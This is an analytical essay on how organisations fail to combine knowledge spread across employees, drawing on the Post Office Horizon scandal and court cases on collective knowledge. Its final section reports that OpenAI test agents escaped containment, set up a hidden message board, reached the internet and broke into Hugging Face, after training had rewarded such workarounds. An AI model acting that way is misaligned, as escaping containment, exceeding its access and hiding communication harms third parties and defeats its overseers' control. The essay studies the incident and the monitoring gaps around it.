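Fujitsu's specialist support staff knew the most about the faults. They logged individual incidents and kept a Known Error Log, which described recurring problems and how to deal with them. In February 2006 one of them, Anne Chambers, wrote that the fault behind the Callendar Square losses "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu told the Post Office about some bugs, but subpostmasters did not see the log. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the 2019 judgment, finally listed the main bugs and the years in which they affected branches.

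The contract left it unclear whether even the Post Office was entitled to the log. In a paper from the group litigation, now among the documents of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office's lawyers explained why they might have considered the log outside its control. The contract covered records of how Fujitsu performed its services, and they had earlier understood that the log was not one of these. They no longer argued this, and said the Post Office had helped the claimants get the log once its relevance was clear. But if the earlier reading had been right, the Post Office could have prosecuted people on Horizon's figures without itself having the right to see a list of Horizon's faults.

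Fujitsu's witnesses also limited themselves to their own side of the contract. When branch data was needed for a case, Fujitsu staff extracted it and signed a statement that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the information. Andy Dunks, who made such a statement for the 2019 trial, told Fraser, "It's not our concern of what's in the data." Two Fujitsu witnesses had used almost identical wording in 2010. Fraser called the wording "meaningless assertion" and found that Dunks had tried to mislead him by denying that Fujitsu had a party line. Judges and juries could easily take such a statement as an assurance that Horizon was reliable, although the witness knew only how to copy records from it.

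Post Office investigators usually started from Horizon's figure and asked the subpostmaster where the money had gone. At least once, the company's criminal lawyers had better information. On 8 October 2010, three days before the trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, they received a note about the "receipts and payments mismatch", a bug that put branch accounts out of step with the Post Office's central records. Nobody told the defence, and Jarnail Singh, the solicitor on the case, later testified that he had not known about the bug at the time. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant.

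Senior executives said much less information had reached them. Alan Cook, managing director from 2006 to 2010, and Paula Vennells, chief executive from 2012 to 2019, both testified that for years they had not realised the Post Office made its own decisions to prosecute. The directors relied on what executives told them. When the board discussed Horizon in July 2013, the general counsel, Susan Crichton, waited outside while Vennells presented her paper.

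The government had a representative on the Post Office board from 2012, but ministers treated Horizon as a matter for the company and answered complaints with what the company told them. Ed Davey, who became the responsible minister in 2010, at first refused to meet Bates. Davey told the inquiry that the Post Office had misled him. By contrast, Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's head in Europe, testified in January 2024 that all parties had known about bugs from the start.

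### McGoey's account of strategic ignorance

In *The Unknowers* (2019), Linsey McGoey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, describes strategic ignorance as creating or exploiting gaps in knowledge to avoid liability for earlier actions. Her article *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) examines how the American drug regulator approved Ketek, an antibiotic that researchers linked to liver failure. She found that knowing about the danger had become a liability, and that doctors, regulators and manufacturers competed to show who had known least.

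This kind of ignorance is odd because people cannot reliably avoid a fact unless they have some idea where they would find it. It need not involve a plot, since one person can take advantage of a gap that others left by accident.

The theory of strategic ignorance is easy to apply too widely, because a fact lost by accident can be just as convenient to lose, as it was for GM's leaders. How people respond once they notice a gap is better evidence. If information is being lost by accident, welcome facts should go missing as well as unwelcome ones, and people with nothing to fear from an answer should look for it. Strategic ignorance should show up in other ways, such as someone deciding not to ask because of what the answer would oblige them to do, discouraging a written record, or narrowing an inquiry to exclude the awkward cases. The legal concept of wilful blindness is narrower, since it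 depends on what a person already suspected.

Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with data for prosecutions, along with a signed statement, but information about bugs rarely reached defendants. This difference proves little by itself, because prosecutors requested branch data case by case and nobody had set up a routine for sending them lists of bugs.

Two documents from 2010 are much stronger evidence. In March, colleagues proposed an investigation of Horizon. Rob Wilson, the head of the criminal law team, objected that the Post Office would have to disclose the investigation to defendants and ought to suspend its prosecutions in the meantime. In August, Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager, wrote a report defending Horizon. He warned that if the Post Office appeared to doubt the system, it would have to halt every prosecution, and courts might ask about people already in prison.

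Both men explained in writing why the company should not investigate Horizon, partly because defendants would find out, so this was not a failure to pass information on. They may well have believed that Horizon was sound, in which case an investigation would have seemed expensive and pointless. Ismay told the inquiry that his managing director had asked him only for reasons to be confident in Horizon, not for both sides. But their confidence was no longer the only reason for leaving Horizon unexamined, and this is the kind of avoidance McGoey describes.

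### Whether Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts

Fraser established how Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts from outside, which the Post Office had for years told subpostmasters, journalists and MPs was impossible. In the first version of Horizon, each branch stored its own data, and software copied messages between the branch and central servers. Fujitsu staff with the right permissions could insert a message at the central servers, and it would reach the branch's accounts. The raw audit data showed who had inserted it, but the standard extracts did not. In Horizon Online, about 30 Fujitsu support staff could add entries with a tool called a Balancing Transaction.

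Godeseth said the insertions were operationally necessary and were carried out in a controlled way. Support staff do sometimes have to repair data, but anyone accused of stealing from a branch needed to know that other people could alter its figures.

Ismay's report in August 2010 stated that Horizon had no "backdoors". He may not have known that this was wrong. That autumn, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss the receipts and payments mismatch, and one option was for Fujitsu to write a figure into the affected branches' accounts. The note of the meeting, which Fraser quoted, warned that this could raise questions of "tampering". Some Post Office staff therefore knew by then that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts. In June 2014 the consultants Deloitte described, in a briefing for the board, how Fujitsu could post Balancing Transactions without a subpostmaster's acceptance.

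On 30 January 2015, a few days before a parliamentary committee was due to question her, Vennells emailed two colleagues about remote access. She asked, "What is the true answer?" She then wrote, "I need to say no it is not possible", and asked them for the reasons. She told the inquiry that a former boss had taught her to get a clear answer by telling people what she would like to say and asking for the information that supports it.

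This explanation is not absurd, since a person determined not to know would be unlikely to put the question in writing. But asking this way is a poor way to find out something unwelcome, because subordinates can see which answer the chief executive wants. The e-mail is consistent with wanting either reassurance or the truth. Because Deloitte's briefing existed, a better question would have had an answer.

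That August, Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC programme *Panorama* about remote changes to branch accounts. The Post Office responded that nobody could edit transactions that branches had recorded. This did not rule out adding new transactions, which could also change a branch's balance.

A minister, Lucy Neville-Rolfe, had meanwhile asked the Post Office's new chairman, Tim Parker, to take a fresh look at the matter. Parker commissioned a review by the barrister Jonathan Swift, who in early 2016 recommended more work on remote access. When Bates and the other claimants began their lawsuit that spring, lawyers advised the Post Office to continue the work as part of its defence, where legal privilege would keep it confidential. Parker gave the minister a summary but did not show the review to her or the board. He testified that the general counsel had advised him to restrict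 it. Following such advice is not evidence of bad faith, and companies need confidential legal advice when someone sues them. But as a result, the directors did not read a report on a question subpostmasters had been asking for years.

By 2019 the Post Office accepted that Fujitsu could add transactions, but maintained that they would be visible. Godeseth's first witness statement said that each one carried a counter number above 32, showing that it came from outside the branch. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, had told him this, and Godeseth learned that it was wrong only weeks before the trial, when colleagues were answering Roll's evidence. He then corrected his statement. Computer Weekly reports that his testimony was so damaging that the Post Office almost had to disown him, although he was one of its main witnesses.

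Godeseth's mistake looks like an honest miscommunication, because he trusted an expert colleague and corrected the record. It got into the evidence because the lawyers had kept Jenkins, the man best able to answer questions about it, out of the witness box. The Post Office could have called him, but it told the court that it had been concerned that the trial might become an investigation of his role in earlier prosecutions.

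### The expert witness and the minutes

Jenkins had testified for the prosecution at Misra's trial. In 2012 the Post Office responded to MPs' concerns by hiring forensic accountants, Second Sight, to investigate Horizon. Jenkins told them about two bugs, including the receipts and payments mismatch. Simon Clarke was a barrister employed by Cartwright King, a law firm that prosecuted for the Post Office, and was working on a case against another subpostmaster at the time. He recorded in his *Hearing note prepared by Simon Clarke in R v Samra* that he first heard about bugs on 27 June 2013. Before that, he had seen no mention of them in any expert report for the prosecution.

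On 15 July Clarke sent the Post Office his *Advice on the use of expert evidence*. He explained that an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever is paying. An expert who knows something that casts doubt on his opinion must tell the solicitor instructing him, who must tell the defence. BBC's *Postmasters tried 'to get away with' blaming IT* quotes Clarke's conclusion that Jenkins had failed to disclose what he knew "in plain breach of his duty as an expert witness". Clarke considered Jenkins's credibility "fatally undermined" and advised against using him again. A later paper by the Post Office's litigation lawyers, published in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Group Litigation*, called the breach serious and possibly criminal.

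Jenkins disputes his part in this. In closing submissions to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), his lawyers argued that the Post Office had blamed him since 2013 for not disclosing bugs that it also knew about. The note that the Post Office's lawyers received before Misra's trial supports the claim that it knew. Jenkins also testified that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him. If so, the lawyers who relied on him also failed, but the defence still did not receive the information.

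The Post Office stopped using Jenkins, and Cartwright King began reviewing old cases. Where the firm's lawyers thought the Post Office should disclose something, they advised it to send defendants Second Sight's interim report and an internal report by Helen Rose, according to testimony at the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). These reports described problems with Horizon but did not mention that the Post Office's own barrister considered its expert unreliable. Misra heard nothing, and the Post Office did not give Clarke's advice to people appealing against their convictions until November 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others.

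Clarke told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry that his job was to advise and that the Post Office took the decisions, sometimes against his advice. The Post Office Project's *Clarke I* (2024), a commentary on his evidence, instead calls him the principal architect of the company's legal response. The two accounts differ on who is answerable for what defendants were not told.

Clarke had also tried to bring the scattered knowledge together. In his advice of 2 August 2013, *Disclosure The Duty to Record and Retain Material*, he recalled telling the Post Office on 3 July to set up a single hub for every Horizon defect, complaint and remedy, so that future experts and prosecutors could consult it. Weekly conference calls followed. He was then told that someone had ordered the destruction of typed minutes from one call, that handwritten minutes were not to be typed up, and that some people did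 not want minutes at all. The reported reason was that anything not in the minutes would not be disclosable. Clarke answered that this was wrong in criminal law, because prosecutors have a duty to record and keep relevant material.

His account was second-hand, and Crichton replied that the Post Office was committed to acting openly and lawfully, so it does not prove that the company had a policy of avoiding records. But if what he heard was accurate, somebody understood what the records were for and discouraged them for that reason. Some GM employees took no notes because they believed the lawyers did not want any, whereas here a lawyer had to write a formal advice to get them.

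The calls had given the Post Office a place to bring together reports of bugs, which it had previously lacked. They also created a new risk for the Post Office, because prosecutors could no longer say that the information was scattered. Collecting reports in one place helps only if the people running the process are willing to have those reports disclosed.

### What the executives said

Vennells told the inquiry in May 2024 that she had been "too trusting" and that colleagues had not given her information she needed. She testified that she had not seen Clarke's July advice at the time. Her account deserves some weight, because lawyers and technical managers repeatedly told executives that Horizon was reliable, and juries had convicted people after hearing challenges to it. Some branches also had real shortfalls, as Williams accepts, so a complaint about Horizon did not prove that Horizon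 was at fault.

Her e-mails from July 2013 are harder to explain this way. When she was considering a review of false accounting cases from the previous five to ten years, Mark Davies, her communications director, warned that it would put the story on front pages. She replied that she would take his "steer". At the inquiry she accepted how the exchange looked, but said she did not recall making a conscious decision against a wider review. Cartwright King's review covered cases only from 1 January 2010. The date had a technical justification, because Horizon Online arrived around then, and an outside barrister, Brian Altman, thought it reasonable. But it excluded everyone convicted earlier on evidence from the first version of Horizon, which Fraser found less reliable than its successor.

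Vennells's reply shows that she accepted Davies's warning about publicity, but not that she expected a wider review to find innocent people. The 2010 documents are clearer on motive because they name the legal consequences to be avoided. For Vennells, the surviving evidence of incuriosity is stronger than the evidence of a plan to stay ignorant.

The police will have to be more exact. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives have interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution and will announce a new timetable after Williams's final report. They had previously hoped to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. If anyone did destroy minutes in July 2013, the police have lost some of the best evidence of what people at the Post Office knew that month.

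## How courts treat knowledge spread across employees

The detectives investigating the Post Office have to prove what particular people knew. Prosecutors who charge a company face a further difficulty, because each employee may have known only part of what mattered. In 1987 an American appeals court upheld a bank's conviction after the trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees knew between them, a doctrine called *collective knowledge*. The same year, an English court refused to add up the faults of the people responsible for a ferry disaster, and the case against the ferry's owner later collapsed.

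### The Bank of New England

American banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government within 15 days. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough, a regular customer of the Bank of New England, handed a teller two to four cheques at once. Each was for less than $10,000, but together they came to more than that, and he received the total in cash as a single sum. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after a grand jury subpoenaed it.

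The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, decided the case as *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). The judges readily held that the bank should have reported the withdrawals, because the duty to report depended on how much cash changed hands, not on the number of cheques. But failing to report was a crime only if it was wilful, which required the bank to know of that duty.

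The trial judge had given the jury two ways to find that the bank knew a withdrawal made with several cheques had to be reported. The first was that any one employee had learned this at work. The second was that employee A knew one part of the requirement, B another and C a third, in which case "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court answered that corporations "compartmentalize knowledge" by splitting their operations into small parts, and that the sum of the parts is what the company knows. It thought the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" for a business organised this way.

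The trial judge treated the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew, but did not combine their intentions in the same way. To convict, the jury also had to find either that one employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations.

The information in this case was less scattered than the decision's reputation suggests. According to the court's opinion, McDonough went to a single teller each time, so that teller saw the whole withdrawal, although Connor Elliott, a Chicago law student, describes him as using different tellers in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*. A May 1983 memo had instructed every branch manager and head teller to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day. A former teller testified that one head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew McDonough's withdrawals were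 reportable and once deliberately did not file because he was "a good customer". A jury that believed this testimony did not need to combine different employees' knowledge. Yet McDonough, Murphy and a second head teller were acquitted, and only the bank was convicted.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the evening of 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck and the ferry capsized within minutes, killing 193 people.

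The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun saw from the car deck that the doors were open but did not think closing them was part of his work. The chief officer, who was supposed to make sure the doors were secure, left for the bridge believing that someone was on the way to close them. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Following the company's normal practice, he assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise.

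Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official investigation, found that managers ashore had known of the danger, and concluded that the whole company suffered from "the disease of sloppiness". The company's ships had gone to sea with their doors open at least five times before, and managers who knew about some of these incidents had not warned the other captains. In 1985 one captain asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed. A manager asked in reply whether the bridge needed an indicator to show that the man responsible was awake and sober. The company fitted lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

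English law made it hard to turn that conclusion into a conviction. Under the identification doctrine, a company was guilty of a crime such as manslaughter only if somebody who counted as its "directing mind and will" was guilty. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a supermarket manager was too junior to count. Relatives of the ferry's victims argued in 1987 that a court should be able to combine the faults of several people. Lord Justice Bingham rejected this, reasoning that evidence against one defendant could not strengthen the case against another and that a company was entitled to the same protection as a person.

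The Crown nevertheless prosecuted the owner, by then called P&O European Ferries (Dover), together with seven individuals. The judge accepted that a company could in principle commit manslaughter, but in October 1990 he stopped the trial and directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior defendants. The prosecution had to show that a senior person had ignored an obvious and serious risk, and experienced seamen had testified that the risk of sailing with the doors open had not occurred to them. Without a guilty senior person, the company could not be convicted either. The Crown then dropped the charges against the chief officer and the assistant bosun.

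This rule was much harsher on small firms. In 1994 a company that ran an outdoor activity centre became the first in England to be convicted of manslaughter, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. Its managing director ran the business himself, so his guilt was also the company's. In a large company, the people who could count as its directing mind usually had little direct involvement in the work that killed someone.

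For deaths, Parliament replaced the rule with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. Prosecutors must now prove that the way an organisation managed its activities caused the death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it, but they no longer need a guilty individual. Senior managers' role must be a substantial element of the failure. The jury may also consider attitudes, policies and accepted practices that encouraged the failure. In a case like the *Herald*, a jury could now consider the dismissive reply about the lights, the silence about earlier sailings and the habit of assuming that the doors were shut, whether or not any one director knew about all three.

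For other crimes, Parliament has changed whose guilt counts. Since December 2023 a company has been guilty of fraud and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within his or her authority. The test of seniority is whether the person plays a significant role in running the whole business or a substantial part of it, which covers many people below the board. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, was meant to extend this rule to every offence. The manager must still have committed the whole offence, however, so three managers who each know a third of the facts do not make the company guilty. Large companies can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud, whatever their managers knew, unless they had reasonable procedures against it. (Financial regulators place separate duties on named managers.)

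English courts still do not combine what different employees knew to find an organisation guilty. When an organisation causes a death, they consider how badly its senior managers organised the work. For most other serious crimes they still look for one guilty person, though that person can now be lower in the hierarchy.

### The argument for adding up, and the missing step

The American argument for collective knowledge runs like this:

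1. A company can act and learn only through people. Courts already treat what employees do and learn at work as the company's own acts and knowledge, and the Supreme Court applied this principle to crimes in 1909.
2. If a company knows one fact through one employee and a second fact through another, it knows both, even if the two employees never meet.
3. The company chose to divide the work and profits from doing so. It is also in the best position to bring the information back together.
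4. If a prosecutor had to find one employee who knew everything, a large company could escape duties that a small shop would have to meet. It would also have a reason to keep its employees' knowledge apart.
5. Courts should therefore treat the company as knowing the sum of what its employees know, and hold it responsible for failing to act on it.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, observes in *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019) that an internal audit can make a company worse off, because the knowledge it produces may turn lawful conduct into a crime. Somebody at the Post Office reportedly saw the same danger in keeping minutes about Horizon's faults. Incentives are a strong reason for the law to treat a company as knowing what its staff know separately, since the company then gains nothing by keeping them apart.

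Diamantis's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* explains why adding together what employees know does not show that a company knew what those facts imply. Suppose that a teller at one branch knows that a customer has withdrawn $5,500. A teller at another branch knows of a second $5,500 withdrawal, but not that the same customer made it. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions totalling more than $10,000. Combining their knowledge gives only these three facts, not the conclusion that the bank must report the withdrawals. To reach that conclusion, somebody has to notice that the customer is the same, add the two sums and compare the total with the limit, and nobody has done so.

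Courts that apply the collective knowledge doctrine tend to draw the inference that connects what employees separately know. In the Bank of New England case, the judge told jurors that the bank knew of the reporting requirement if what its employees separately knew "amounted to" knowledge of it. But any set of facts supports an unlimited number of inferences, and a company that knew all of them would know every fraud, defect and coincidence that anyone could work out from its files. Diamantis therefore thinks courts switch, often without noticing, between a version of the doctrine that adds almost nothing and one that has no limit.

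### Knowledge or negligence

A company that fails to combine information held by different employees may only have been careless, and many offences require more than that. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit relied on this distinction in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010).

Science Applications was advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. Its contract required it to avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. The company was also working for companies involved in recycling such material from government buildings at Oak Ridge. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law that imposes triple damages on contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment.

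The trial judge told the jury to treat everything Science Applications' employees knew as "one collective pool of information". If that pool gave a reasonably complete picture of false claims, the jury could find that the company had acted knowingly. The jury awarded $78 for the breach of contract itself, but it also found that the company had acted knowingly, and Science Applications faced liability of almost $6.5 million.

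The appeals court upheld the $78 award but ordered a new trial on the false claims. Under the judge's instruction, jurors could have found fraud even if no employee had known about both the commission's contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Congress had defined "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but meant to exclude honest mistakes and ordinary negligence. Quoting another appeals court, the judges objected to basing liability on "scraps of 'innocent' knowledge".

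The D.C. Circuit said that if a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, this could help to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. A plaintiff would still have to prove one of those, and could not simply add up what the employees knew. The two American decisions are more alike than they look, because the Boston jury also had to find something worse than bad communication, either in one employee or in the bank as a whole.

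The prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, tested whether the doctrine could go further. One of the company's gas pipelines had exploded in San Bruno in 2010, killing eight people. Prosecutors told a grand jury that it could charge PG&E with wilful breaches of pipeline safety law based on the actions of all its employees. PG&E objected that no court had ever combined intent from several people in this way, but in December 2015 the judge refused to dismiss the charges. In August 2016 the trial jury convicted the company on five safety counts and one count of obstructing the accident investigation, and acquitted it on six record-keeping counts, as SFBay's *PG&E convicted of safety violations in San Bruno explosion* reports.

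Sources disagree about what this verdict established. Business Crimes Bulletin's *Utility Company Convicted for Regulatory Violations Based on Corporate Collective Knowledge* (2016) presents it as a victory for the doctrine. But Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, cite the judge's final instruction, which allowed the jury to find that PG&E had acted wilfully only if a particular employee had. They are defence lawyers with an interest in reading the case narrowly, but an instruction in the court record is better evidence than a headline. The verdict therefore does not show that jurors may find a company acted wilfully when no individual employee did.

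The penalty was small for a large utility. According to the Department of Justice, the maximum fine was $500,000 for each of the six counts, or $3 million in total. The judge also ordered PG&E to set up a compliance programme and spend up to $3 million on advertisements telling the public what it had done, the department said.

### American practice in 2026

Lawyers disagree about how widely American courts accept collective knowledge. Elliott writes that most of the federal appeals circuits have adopted it, while Diamantis says that most still look for one employee with all the necessary knowledge. Part of the disagreement may come from counting judges who have mentioned the doctrine with approval together with the few who have needed it to decide a case. Nyquist and colleagues point out that even in the Bank of New England case, the appeals court's discussion of intent relied on what one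 head teller had done.

They argue that the cases in which judges combined employees' knowledge to find a wilful offence, many of them about trucking companies, were unusual. The company had a specific duty, such as following a safety rule. The courts counted indifference to that duty as wilful, and the facts suggested that the company had deliberately disregarded it. Most federal prosecutions of companies do not fit this description.

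Federal prosecutors have also lost interest in the theory. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said that its foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct, not "collective knowledge theories". In December he and the deputy attorney general, Todd Blanche, told a conference that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only when they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. This policy allowed exceptions and did not change what courts may do. Nyquist and colleagues still advise companies not to appear to exploit silos, since prosecutors might treat that as intentional.

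By March 2026, a company ran little risk of federal prosecution if its employees had each innocently held part of the truth. The risk was greater if one employee knew the whole truth or if someone had deliberately kept the pieces apart.

### Diamantis's three sums of money

Diamantis begins his alternative with an arithmetic problem: do $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 add up to at least five dollars? Most people do not know straight away, although they have all the information they need. They first have to work out that the total is $4.94. Diamantis wants courts to distinguish in the same way between the information a company holds and what it has worked out.

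His test depends on "effort" and "obviousness". Effort is what it would have cost the company to run a system that gathered the pieces, drew the inference and put an employee in a position to know the result. Obviousness depends on how similar companies would have handled the same information. The cheaper the system and the more common it is among competitors, the stronger the case for treating the company as if it had known. A bank with computerised accounts could match two $5,500 withdrawals at different branches at little cost, and if other banks do so, it should not be able to plead ignorance. A bank that would have had to compare paper slips from every branch by hand would have a much better excuse.

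Diamantis's test is better than attributing either no inferences or all of them to a company, and it gives companies a reason to install inexpensive systems without requiring them to search for everything. It also partly corrects for hindsight. GM could have discovered its altered ignition switch by taking apart two switches and comparing them, which looks almost free once one knows which part to examine. The test counts the cost of a system that would have picked out that comparison from all the others, which is a fairer measure of what GM failed to do.

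Comparing a company with others in its industry is a less satisfactory way to judge its conduct. The *Herald*'s owner could have fitted warning lights quickly and cheaply. But other ferry operators' practices had been no safer in this respect, and their evidence had helped to defeat the manslaughter case. If a whole industry neglects the same danger, a test based on whether the danger was obvious will protect every company in it.

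The test may also amount to negligence, because it depends on what a company could have found out at a reasonable cost. The D.C. Circuit objected to punishing companies for negligence as if they were knowing wrongdoers. Diamantis has a partial answer, because courts make similar judgements about people. A teller who hands the same customer $5,500 twice in one morning would have a weak defence if he claimed that he had never added the two amounts. But he knows about both payments, so it is much more natural to say that he knows the total. When employees at two branches each know about only one payment, Diamantis's test is a sensible way to decide when to blame the company, but calling the result "knowledge" stretches the word.

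Elliott avoids the word by asking whether a company's internal controls could take in the information that the law requires it to handle. This works best where a statute specifies that information, as the bank's reporting duty did. For a general crime such as fraud, Elliott would also look at other firms' practices, and so faces the same difficulty as Diamantis.

### Why wilful blindness does not reach honest silos

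*Wilful blindness* means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true, and courts have long treated it much like knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A smuggler who strongly suspects that his suitcase contains drugs and deliberately avoids opening it meets both requirements.

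Some lawyers would use this idea to limit the collective knowledge doctrine. As Elliott explains, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that the Bank of New England decision makes sense only if the bank had been wilfully blind. That reading fits the evidence fairly well, because the bank's employees thought McDonough's withdrawals were strange and speculated that he was a bookmaker, yet nobody asked whether the bank should report the withdrawals.

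The doctrine does not apply when information is divided among honest employees, because none of them has the necessary suspicion. Each teller in Diamantis's example sees an ordinary withdrawal and has no reason to ask about a second one. At Hixon, the ministry officials who planned routes for heavy loads did not suspect that the crossing's timings were dangerous, so they did not deliberately avoid checking them. Combining such people's innocent thoughts does not create a suspicion that none of them had.

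Elliott also argues that if a company knows everything its employees know, it cannot be avoiding that knowledge. A court can escape this contradiction by looking at particular people, such as an executive who suspected the truth and told subordinates not to report it. But then the case depends on one person's state of mind again, and there is no such person when information was divided without anyone trying to avoid it.

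Wilful blindness requires suspicion, so it also excludes some strategic ignorance. The two Post Office managers who argued against investigating Horizon in 2010 were not wilfully blind if they sincerely believed the system was sound.

### Whether punishment would deter

Diane Vaughan doubts that any of these rules would prevent much harm of the kind she studied at NASA. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she criticises the assumption that organisations break rules because managers have weighed the expected gains against the likely penalties. The threat of punishment works on people who make that calculation. The managers who approved *Challenger*'s launch thought they were following the rules, so they did not weigh the penalties for breaking them.

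Vaughan supports this with research on organisations that did break rules. Peter Grabosky reviewed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. A study of imprisoned white-collar offenders found no sign, over more than ten years, that prison had deterred them from reoffending. Surveys that asked managers about hypothetical crimes found some deterrent effect in some situations. Vaughan distrusts even this result, because the researchers told the managers that the conduct was illegal and spelled out the costs, which rarely happens at work.

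Vaughan still thinks punishment is appropriate, to make people answer publicly for harm and to compensate those who suffered it. But she objects that it does not change the situation the next person in the job will face, a point she later repeated about *Columbia*. She also warns that a fine can make matters worse by taking money from an organisation that was already cutting corners to compete.

Her argument is strongest for the engineer or manager who does not know that anything is wrong, and weaker for the executives who decide years earlier how much to spend on detecting problems, because companies do calculate that cost. Diamantis notes that JPMorgan, the American bank, employed three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents. The threat of a penalty would not have helped a teller see a withdrawal at another branch, but it might persuade a bank to buy software that would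 show it to her.

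## OpenAI and the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and the company did not realise that its agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. But about six weeks before the intrusion began, some of its staff had noticed the behaviour that led to it.

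Unlike the bank in Diamantis's example, OpenAI already had monitoring software, which reads what its models write while they reason and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI ran it on many of its training runs and on most of its internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests, so it depended on people to recognise the danger and tell somebody.

The main source for what those people knew is a 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. It is the company's account of its own conduct and identifies staff only by function.

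### The warning signs

The agents behind the intrusion were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards for the test to measure the models' full ability, and relied on the test environment to contain them. The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to communicate with one another, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Agents in training had begun using this service as a message board in May, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet through it.

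OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on five occasions before they connected their agents with Hugging Face:

| Date | Who saw what | How they classified it | Whom it reached | What would have completed the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Not disclosed | Not the leaders of the July response | Training records showing that agents were learning such behaviour |
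| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to agents using the board and moving through the network | Activity that did not justify stopping the test | On-call staff; OpenAI mentions nobody senior | The sightings in May; the agents' takeover of the package service a day earlier |
| 5 July | Incident responders found an administrator-level break-in after the package service failed | A security breach of one service | The leaders of incident response | Knowledge of the message board |
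| 17 July | Staff learned that someone had broken into Hugging Face | Another company's breach, which might have exposed OpenAI's data | Hugging Face, which OpenAI contacted as a customer | Records of the agents' own activity |
| 19 July | Responders followed up an alert about unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | Unexpected behaviour by models in a test | Incident responders, then executives | Hugging Face's evidence |

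The team in May saw agents using the internet even though OpenAI had cut them off from it, so the team could tell without anyone else's information that something had gone wrong. To judge how serious it was, somebody would also have had to look at the training records. A model in training receives a reward for completing a task, and behaviour that earns rewards becomes more common. OpenAI discovered after the intrusion that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round broken tools in ways that nobody intended, and that they did this more as one training run went on. The team had therefore seen behaviour that OpenAI was unintentionally teaching.

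OpenAI has not named the team or explained what the team did next. The team may have told nobody, told people who could do nothing, or told people who did not think it mattered. These are different faults with different remedies, and the published evidence does not show which one occurred.

The responders in June understood more than the table shows. A monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in the research network, and they traced it to ExploitGym. They worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has not said why. One innocent possibility is that they took the signs of hacking for normal test activity, because ExploitGym asks agents to break into software.

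It was also a Saturday, and the alerts of 5 and 19 July both came on Sundays. Senior staff may have been harder to reach, though OpenAI has not offered this as an explanation.

### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the package service, and it stopped working. The next day responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had administrator-level control. They took the service offline, removed the login details that agents had been sharing, closed the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. On 6 July OpenAI told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent was on the internet again, and that afternoon agents started a new message board.

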